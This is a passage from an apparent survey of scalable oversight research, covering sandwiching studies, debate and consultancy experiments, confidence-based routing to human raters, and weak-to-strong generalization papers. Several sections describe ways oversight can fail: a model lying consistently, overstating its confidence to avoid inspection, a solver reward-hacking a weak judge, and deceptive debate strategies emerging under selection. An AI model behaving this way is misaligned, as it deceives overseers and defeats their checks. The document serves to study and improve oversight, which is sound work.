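In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they gave an initial answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then revised their answer. Their instructions included the questioning strategies that had seemed to work in 2022. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat.

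Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and they answered 72 of these 192 correctly. Given their overall score, they also missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, so they lost more correct answers by rejecting the model's answers than they gained.

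Not all of the 72 successes are evidence of good oversight. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Catching contradictions would not work against a model that lies consistently.

Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy. It did help on the questions where the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

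#### More time, more money and the open internet

Participants in the first study may have lacked commitment, time or a way to check the model's claims, so the second study addressed all three problems. Its participants were 106 freelancers who had done well on a small version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They read a fixed argument that GPT-4 had written for the answer it chose, instead of chatting with the model. This setup is called open consultancy. The instructions described the AI as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

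Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its argument. This list was the assistance under test, and it didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it, again no better than accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Experts judged that only about 40% of the listed questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

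Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the list did significantly worse than those without it. In the second wave of 39, who earned a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers, the two groups did about equally well. The second wave also had different instructions, so the cause of the change is unclear.

Ten more people worked with the internet alone, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and the lowest scored 50%.

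#### Confirmation bias

Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong argument can contain many true claims, and confirming any of them may make the conclusion seem more likely. For example, a reader might confirm that an argument cites the right statute and become surer of a conclusion that doesn't follow from that statute.

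The researchers expect the same bias outside the laboratory. If evaluators have to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own alignment, they will know what it claims, and they may trust it because it is usually right about other things.

The study doesn't isolate the bias, because online evidence on hard questions can also mislead people who have no prior opinion. A cleaner test would compare how research changes the confidence of people who have seen the AI's answer and people who haven't. The ten people without AI answers are too few for this comparison.

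### Letting the AI's confidence decide who answers

In these studies, each person had to work out when to trust the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used a fixed rule to decide this instead. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. More careful human raters supplied the gold labels.

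The AI rater searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, which was a fairly good guide to how often it was right. When confidence was above 0.62, the AI's verdict stood. Otherwise, a majority vote of human raters decided.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and people's majority votes on 80.6%. When people decided only 280 sentences (15%) and the AI decided the rest, accuracy was 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, a gain of 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points across all sentences.

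The figure of 89.3% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose a cutoff that gave one of the best results on these same sentences, though a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone. A more serious limit is that the rule relies on the AI's confidence being a reliable guide to its accuracy. If a model were confidently wrong, or overstated its confidence to avoid inspection, the human raters would not see its errors.

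#### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of its work, and a tenth worked without help. The danger was over-reliance, where people follow the AI and make errors they would not have made alone.

Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning and evidence did best when the AI was right, at about 86% accuracy. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Showing raters only the verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, as in a one-round debate, didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right either.

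Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that improved accuracy overall. It raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% for unassisted raters to 73.3%. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters were shown evidence, two points higher than when they had no assistance. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round with the same pool of raters. By a third round, individual raters without assistance had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. In that round, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them significantly worse.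 Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help changes as people gain experience.

### Why few groups have repeated the design

Practice effects are one reason sandwiching has spread slowly. Researchers can restore a weak model to its starting point and reuse it indefinitely, but people who have done a task once supervise differently the second time. Small changes in instructions and pay can also affect the results, so researchers have to pilot the procedure for a new study before collecting data.

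Human participants also cost far more. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the main groups produced 5,088 answers at $17.50 each, a total of about $89,000 before bonuses for roughly 1,700 hours of research. The whole search for weak-to-strong methods by Anthropic's nine agents cost about $18,000. A full sandwiching experiment would also require experts' time, and none of these human studies had experts supervise the same model for comparison.

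The task must also be hard enough that non-experts fail and the model is unreliable, but easy enough that experts can grade the results. A better model can make an old task useless, whereas in a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers can replace both models and keep the dataset.

#### Simulated non-experts

Researchers can save time by having a language model play the non-expert. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* for software requirements, the documents that describe what a program should do. They present the work as a sandwiching experiment in which non-experts guide a strong model to expert-level results. In the main results, however, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 played the non-experts, and another language model graded the documents.

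Their system splits a request, such as a recipe-sharing website, into a tree of small decisions. At each branch, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't know" or "don't care". The system updates the remaining questions after each answer, then writes a requirements document. The score is the share of the user's intended requirements that the document satisfies.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
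|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline 54% improvement is the tree's gain over free conversation with Gemini, where free conversation did worse than no conversation. The tree's gain over the coding tool was 19% with Gemini and only 3.5% with Claude.

The simulated user received instructions to act like a non-expert, but it also received the complete list of intended requirements, so it could recognise the right option whenever the system offered it. Real users often don't know what they want until they see it, and they may pick an option only because it sounds professional. The experiment is useful, but it mostly tests how efficiently the system can extract a known list through small questions and leaves out much of what makes human supervision weak.

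Zhou and colleagues also hired one real non-expert, who used the system on 10 cases. The documents improved as the conversation went on. Because only one person took part, this shows only that someone can use the system.

Simulation has a further problem when the stand-in is a weaker model and both models have the goal of answering correctly. The weaker model's best strategy is then to accept every answer the stronger one gives. Researchers must therefore build in a conflict between the two, for instance by instructing the stronger model to mislead the weaker one.

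### When the model alone does better

Bowman and colleagues could measure success by whether the pair beat both the person and the model. That standard becomes very hard to meet as models improve. For questions with two possible answers,

pair's accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and w is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. The pair beats the model only if

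w > (1 − r) × a / (1 − a)

Suppose a person accepts 98% of a model's right answers. To be more accurate than the model alone, they have to catch more than 6% of its errors if it is right 75% of the time, and more than 38% if it is right 95% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, they can't do better than the model even by catching every error, because they wrongly reject more right answers than there are wrong ones.

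But if a few errors could be disastrous, an overseer needs to catch every error. Accuracy counts a needless correction and a missed catastrophe equally. With a very accurate model, the way to maximize accuracy is to stop checking, which offers no protection if the model is deceptive.

An alternative is to score people separately on the questions the model gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both did this and found effects that the overall scores had hidden. But if this were the only score, a person who rejected every answer would do well.

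Researchers can also make errors more common. In many debate experiments, the comparison condition has a model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it scores only 50%. Recchia and colleagues object that this doesn't test how people respond to a system they know is usually right. They prefer to compare new methods with open consultancy, and in 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a method had beaten it.

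A third approach is to look for the cases where people still add something, as the Google DeepMind team did. This fits a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that both teams cite. People and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though combinations tended to gain where people were already better than the AI. But if AI raters improve faster than people do, the share of sentences sent to human raters will shrink from 15%.

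Cotra's original test measures whether non-experts can get a model to perform as well as it does under expert supervision. It doesn't compare a human-model pair with the model alone, so a pair that did worse than the model would not count as a failure if the non-experts had trained that model themselves. But the test can't be run on tasks where no experts can judge the model's work.

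## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Sandwiching is expensive partly because it needs experts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created experts cheaply by letting only some participants read a story, which made them experts on it and left the others as non-experts.

The stories came from QuALITY, the reading dataset on which Bowman and colleagues had given people only five minutes per question. Michael and colleagues let the judge see only short quotations from the story. The stories are science fiction, so general knowledge doesn't help. In 91% of the debates, judges began by giving each of the two possible answers a probability between 45% and 55%. The dataset had an answer key because its creators had collected answers from people with unlimited time.

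### Two protocols and a scoring rule

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Their argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy for a debater who wants to win.

In the version Michael and colleagues used, two debaters defend opposite answers, one of which is correct. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they take turns. In each turn a debater may write 750 characters, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows the words are real but not whether the debater has left out something important. A round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story.

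After each round, the judge states a probability for each answer and either continues or stops. The judge's score is

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who continues twice scores −0.25 after ending at 90% on the correct answer and −3.42 after ending at 90% on the wrong one. A judge who stops immediately at even odds scores −1. The rule therefore rewards judges for reporting their doubts honestly and for not prolonging the debate.

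The comparison condition is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who is randomly assigned the correct or the incorrect answer. It is meant to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a rater who can't tell true from false faces a model that sometimes argues for the false answer.

### Human debaters, then language models

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. The difference in accuracy disappeared when GPT-4 played the debaters or the consultant: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

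GPT-4 was not good at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken judgements in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. In about half of the mistaken judgements in debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. Michael and colleagues inferred that greater skill in arguing would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they added consultancy in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, partway through collecting the data, and the participants changed over the same months.

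Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the prediction about skill with language models as debaters. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that had not seen the story picked the most convincing one. No step used the answer key. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones. With consultants, judges' accuracy fell as persuasiveness increased.

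The table gives judges' accuracy in per cent on QuALITY questions in both studies. The studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, which are now several generations old.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50 | 80 | 78 | 92.5 (estimate) |
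| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 | At least 89 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

Even these experiments aren't exactly comparable, because Michael and colleagues left out questions that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story, and Khan and colleagues didn't.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, kept the hidden stories but changed the reward. They evolved debating instructions over 20 generations, with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, selecting one population for winning debates and another for helping the judge reach the correct answer. The instructions selected for winning did as well as or better than the others on new questions, and the gap between their training and test scores was up to 13.94% smaller. Some of the training sets contained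 only three to ten questions, which makes overfitting to the truth-based reward easy. In one run, strategies built on deception overtook those built on rational argument in the last two generations, although the method is meant to favour honesty.

#### How much consultancy loses by design

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because its expert is wrong half the time. From the figures for human consultants, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer, since that figure and 60% average to 74%. Suppose instead that the consultant chose which answer to defend and chose correctly with probability a. If judges behaved as before,

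judge's accuracy = 0.88a + 0.60(1 − a)

Judge accuracy reaches 84%, the score for human debate, when the consultant is right about 86% of the time (a ≈ 0.86). A consultant who is right more often than that would give judges better accuracy than the debates did. Open consultancy, the baseline that Recchia and colleagues prefer, lets the expert choose which answer to argue for.

When the consultant chose wrongly, though, judges in this example would still be fooled 40% of the time.

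### Replacing the person with a weaker model

Hiding the text also made it easy to replace the human judge with a model. A model that has not read the story is as much a non-expert as a person who hasn't, and it can judge hundreds of debates in hours instead of weeks. With a model as judge, researchers can also use tasks that most people could do but a limited model can't.

Replacing human non-experts with simulated ones makes experiments faster, but it gives researchers no practice in working with real people, whose misunderstandings and changing habits are part of the problem. Debate does supply the conflict that an experiment with a simulated non-expert needs, because one side defends the wrong answer. Methods that don't assign anyone to defend a wrong answer are harder to test this way.

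Another objection, which also applies to debate with human judges, is that the judge only chooses between two fixed answers. Cotra was originally interested in how people communicate what they want to a model more capable than they are, which such a judge never has to do. A closer imitation would give the small model a goal that the large one can't see, then check whether the large one ends up pursuing it.

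Khan and colleagues ran the same experiment with human and model judges, so their results can be used to check how well models stand in for people. Both kinds of judge did best with debate, worse with consultancy and worst with no help. But debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points with human judges and by 22 with model judges, mainly because a lone consultant misled the models so easily. Testing only models would have roughly doubled the estimate of debate's advantage over consultancy for people.

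Model judges were also influenced by the order of the answers and preferred longer arguments. Khan and colleagues therefore judged each debate twice, reversing the order the second time, and capped every transcript at 900 words. The stories are in the public domain, so a model might have read them in pretraining, but the judge scored 48% unaided, which suggests that it remembered nothing useful.

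### When nothing is hidden

When debaters can read a story that the judge cannot, giving the judge the story would remove their advantage. More capable AI systems will presumably also have an advantage over their overseers in reasoning and skill, which no document could remove. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of advantage on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the judges were four models ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

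Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Against a judge who simply answered the question alone, the results split:

- **Hidden article.** Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article helped more than debate did, for all the judges.
- **Text questions with nothing hidden.** Debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better without it.
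- **Images.** Debate and answering alone came out about the same.

Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so its result is weak evidence about overseeing a stronger model. The two middle judges fit the intended situation best, and they gained little or nothing. Much of the benefit on QuALITY therefore probably came from debaters passing on facts that the judge lacked.

Kenton and colleagues also reanalysed their transcripts as though the expert had chosen its own answer. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate, as the calculation above would suggest for an expert who chose correctly 88% of the time. But judges found a consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they caught many more of the stronger model's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers.

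In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both became more accurate with a consultant who was right and much less accurate with one who was wrong, while debate gave smaller gains and was less risky. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) measures this trade-off by running each protocol once with the expert arguing for the truth and once with it arguing for a falsehood, then taking the difference between the expert's two scores. A judge who believes everything yields a difference of zero, however often the expert is right. The benchmark created a gap between expert and judge by using stronger models as experts, some with a calculator, on 100 school mathematics problems that the judge could read in full.

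#### A critic that knows more than the judge

A skill gap between judge and debaters can favour debate under some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, and a second model say whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

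They measured the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The gains from adding a critic were:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 |
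| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis because it comes from only five pairs, and the pairs that gained were also the most capable. The rule is still useful because anyone can measure both conditions before relying on a debate, at least on tasks with known answers.

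Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique produced nearly all the benefit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a control for this, in which the judge sees two experts' independent arguments in random order. If this works as well as debate, the experts' replies to each other add nothing.

#### People with mistaken beliefs

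Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) withheld no text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the newest study with human judges. The 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 presented the arguments. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

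Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). With a consultant it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen if people had only dropped a false belief and then guessed. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups that small the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily be due to chance. The result is encouraging about debate, but it is weaker evidence than the before-and-after comparison suggests.

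The contrast with model judges in the title is even less clear. When the commercial models were not told what to believe, they were right on roughly 85% to 93% of the claims before reading a debate, so debate had little to correct. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant. When the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief, which put their accuracy near 50%, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, both significantly. The three small open models got worse or stayed much the same. At most, the study shows that a model judge's response to debate poorly predicts a person's.

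### What the shared design allowed, and what it fixed in place

These studies built on one another more than most of the weak-to-strong literature did. Khan and colleagues reused the protocols and dataset from Michael and colleagues to test one of that study's predictions. Kenton and colleagues then based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues and found where the result stopped holding. Separate groups also found no benefit from extending the debate. Letting judges ask questions didn't help in Khan and colleagues' study, three rounds were no better than one in Kenton and colleagues', and rebuttals didn't help in Elasky and colleagues'.

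The design depended on verified quotations from a short text. Khan and colleagues say that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge would have no way to find out. Few real disputes come with such a tool. Later work has also repeated debate's favourable comparison with consultancy without its qualifications. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites the three early studies together as finding that judges do worse with a consultant who is wrong half the time, although in the first study this held for human experts but not for GPT-4.

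### Training against the judge

The three early studies also did not train a model on the judge's verdicts, which is what debate was meant for. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics problems, again with nothing hidden except the models' private reasoning. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

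Without a critic, the solver learned to write solutions that the judge wrongly accepted, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge. The researchers report this as 45% of the performance gap recovered:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

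The floor here is the score of the model trained without a critic, whereas weak-to-strong studies use the weak supervisor's own score. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the problems, and measured from that floor, the same result would be about 76%. The more important gain is that accuracy held up after its peak, because someone without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The benefit depended on limiting each critique to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right.

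## What the pattern of follow-up papers shows

The weak-to-strong design has drawn many more follow-up papers than sandwiching. A 2026 review of the field by Yao and colleagues cites 30 of them, 20 dated 2025. The review lists 16 of the 30 as theoretical work. The rest investigate when the effect occurs, apply it to new tasks, or try to strengthen it.

### What one experiment costs

A weak-to-strong study needs only two models and a labelled dataset, with no participants, and it produces one number per dataset.

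The basic experiment takes three training runs per dataset, one each for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, so EleutherAI needed about 75 runs to cover its 25 datasets. The team kept each run small by updating only a few added weights, going through the data at most three times and loading one example into memory at a time. Wen and colleagues' runs, on models of half a billion and 4 billion parameters, each took less than two hours. A beginner can run OpenAI's released code on its smallest models, GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, with a single rented graphics card.

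Testing another method takes even less compute. The supervisor and the ceiling model already exist, so a new loss function needs only one more training run per dataset, or a few if the researchers average over random seeds. A paper proposing a new method therefore needs about the least compute of any contribution that still involves training a model.

Costs rise when researchers vary the models as well. OpenAI's script covers every pairing in its list of models, including each model with itself. With n models and one gold-label run for each, that makes

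runs per dataset = n + n(n + 1)/2

Testing five models takes 20 runs, and testing ten takes 65. At two hours per run, that is 40 hours of computing for five models and 130 for ten, for each dataset. This probably explains why many follow-ups use only one or two pairs of models, although OpenAI's main findings were about how the effect changes with model size.

Questions about pretraining take even more computing to answer, because they can require training a large model from scratch. Yao and colleagues give this as one reason other researchers had neglected the subject. They avoided most of the computing by using published checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo.

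### Code, prizes and grants

OpenAI worked to get the design copied. In his December 2023 preview talk, Burns said that alignment felt more like "a normal ML problem" than ever before, with plenty of easy progress still to be made. He promised open code, more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper, and $7 million in grants. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants.

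OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes the resulting $10 million programme, which the company ran with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that at least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures.

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Its list of topics began with weak-to-strong generalization, ahead of interpretability and scalable oversight.

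Recipients' announcements give a partial picture of what OpenAI funded. In *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the University of Oxford's engineering department reported a Fast Grant for interpretability research on the internal reasoning of language models and put the acceptance rate below 2%.

Washington University in St. Louis's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports that computer scientist Chien-Ju Ho received $133,000 to study how and when weak human supervision can improve strong models. The university compares this to chess, where a novice may learn more from a slightly better player than from a world champion. The announcement doesn't mention the Fast Grants, though the amount and subject are consistent with one. The University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next Generation AI Systems* reports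 an award to Yu Meng for work on preparing for systems more intelligent than people.

The three announcements show that OpenAI funded more than copies of its own experiment, though not how it divided the money. Ho's project concerns human supervisors, whom the copies leave out.

The team that produced the 2023 weak-to-strong paper dissolved in mid-2024, within about a year of its founding, according to *Technical AI Safety Research*, an online overview of the field. Its members continued the work elsewhere. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on the paper, were among the researchers behind Anthropic's automated search for weak-to-strong methods.

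### Fifteen follow-up designs

The table covers fifteen follow-ups from 2024 to 2026, including at least one from each group in Yao and colleagues' review. All of them report experiments on real data or in simulated environments, so the table leaves out purely mathematical papers. The selection also favours studies that describe their models and data clearly, which may make the literature look more careful than it is.

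The fourth column gives the standard the researchers used to judge their students. "Gold-trained student" means the same strong model trained on correct labels. In the last column, "same data" means the main results come from new examples of the kind the student trained on.

| Study | Supervisor and student | Data | Upper reference | Compared on the same data | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
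| Charikar and colleagues | Small versions of MolBERT; MolBERT | Three molecule datasets | Gain predicted from disagreement | Tests a theorem | Same data |
| Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan | Two-word rule; classifier on SentenceBERT | Film reviews | Proven error bound | Tests a theorem | Same data |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50; ViT-B, among others | ImageNet, CIFAR-100 | Gold-trained student | Distillation, confidence loss | Same data |
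| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B; Llama 3 8B | 25 language datasets | Gold-trained student | Naive fine-tuning, confidence loss | Same data |
| Ye, Xiao and Hui | GPT-2 small; GPT-2 medium | Unsafe prompts, toxic text, privacy policies | Gold-trained student | Naive fine-tuning, voting supervisors | Same data |
| Mallen and Belrose | Small Qwen; Llama 3 8B | Several of OpenAI's language datasets | Gold labels for the same budget | Weak labels, gold labels, mixtures | Same data |
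| Goel and colleagues | Four models of 1–3B; three of 7–9B | 15 of OpenAI's language datasets | Gold-trained student, alone and combined with the supervisor | Confidence loss throughout | Same data |
| Lang, Huang and Li | GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B; Qwen-14B | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA | Gold-trained student | Naive fine-tuning, confidence loss | Same data |
| *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* | Llama 3 8B; Llama 3 70B, and a DeepSeek pair | GSM8K, MATH | Gold-trained student | Naive fine-tuning | Same data |
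| Ye, Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B; Llama 2 13B | Three simulated environments | Expert demonstrations plus preference training | Demonstrations alone, random pairs | Same environments |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Small open models; GPT-4o-mini or GPT-3.5 Turbo | Personas, GSM8K | Training on a capable model's answers | Direct weak training, label refinement | Same data |
| Jeon and colleagues | AlexNet; classifier on DINO, and language pairs | Images, reviews, medical questions, preferences | Student trained on gold labels for the new data | Naive fine-tuning, averaged supervisors | Supervisor labels data from a new source |
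| Liu and colleagues | Pretrained image models | Four image datasets | Gain over the teacher | Ordinary student | Mix of groups varies |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 1B or Qwen 1.7B; 8B model of the same family | Six preference datasets | Gold-trained student | Naive fine-tuning, confidence loss, SEAM | Same data and other preference datasets |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat; Qwen3-4B-Base | Chat preferences, mathematics, code | Gold-trained student | Four earlier methods, prompting | Other datasets and tasks, then Claude Sonnet 4 |

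Nine of the fifteen studies use a student trained on gold labels as their standard, but they share it only in name, because their training methods, numbers of labels and scores differ. The other six use different measures, such as the gain over the teacher or the value of labels bought for the same money.

The datasets overlap only a little. Four rows use some or all of OpenAI's language datasets, and the two most recent rows share HelpSteer3. The studies by EleutherAI and by Mallen and Belrose come closest to a common benchmark, since both use a small Qwen model to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

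Follow-up papers still usually compare their methods with naive fine-tuning and OpenAI's confidence loss. Le and colleagues and Wen and colleagues are the clearest examples of researchers who reran newer methods alongside their own. The obstacle to doing this is the time it takes to get someone else's method working properly, since adding a baseline needs only one more run per dataset.

Public code should make it easier to check another group's method. Guo and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Wen and colleagues all released theirs. *Super(ficial)-alignment* comes with code and data, and gives the formula for every conflict it sets up between the weak model's goal and other goals. So far, though, researchers have mostly reused code to build the basic experiment, and much less often to check each other's methods.

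Every supervisor in the second column is a neural network, except for one rule that counts two words. None of the fifteen studies used human supervisors, although Burns and colleagues had suggested using people at a third-grade level.

#### One idea that passed through three groups

Follow-up papers have taken up earlier ideas more than earlier measurements. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) built on Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's theory of neighbouring examples to study which kinds of data help. It proposed that what matters is "overlap density", the share of examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can learn and a harder one that only the strong model can learn. The strong model can learn the harder pattern from the weak model's correct labels on these examples.

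In 2026, one of Anthropic's agents produced a method it also called overlap density, which scores each training example on four signals and trains the student on the best half. One signal is how many of the example's nearest neighbours in the strong model's internal representation have the same weak label. Another is whether a simple classifier can predict the weak label from that representation.

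On chat preferences the method reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues present it as an example of the "alien" ideas that their agents found. Its signals differ from those in the 2024 definition, but its name and its use of neighbours suggest that it draws on the earlier papers, which the agent could have seen in pretraining. If it does, theory led to a method that was then tested against rivals on equal terms, which is rare in this literature.

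Citations alone are weaker evidence. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), which studies a broader family of training losses, cites at least eleven earlier weak-to-strong papers. Researchers in the field clearly read one another's work, but a citation doesn't make the results of two methods comparable.

### Which follow-ups researchers thought mattered

Few people have written down which of these papers they consider important. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists only four outputs under weak-to-strong generalization for that year:

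- Goel and colleagues' study of shared mistakes
- Lang, Huang and Li's paper on debate
- Yao, Yang and colleagues' bounds on accuracy and calibration
- *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, which studies how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability

Yao and colleagues cite 20 papers from the same year. The difference partly reflects haste, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each topic, but it also reflects their purpose. They describe the goal as finding techniques that supervise stronger models better than RLHF does, then tracking whether those techniques fail as models become more capable. Most of the fifteen studies in the table address the first step, and few address the second, because it needs a range of model sizes.

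Two participants in AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, gave an earlier assessment in *A review of weak to strong generalization*, written a few months after OpenAI's paper. They counted Hase and colleagues' easy-to-hard study and Guo and colleagues' vision study as the other key papers. They called OpenAI's empirical results "not promising on their own" and said the paper's value was that it turned alignment into an analogy researchers can work on.

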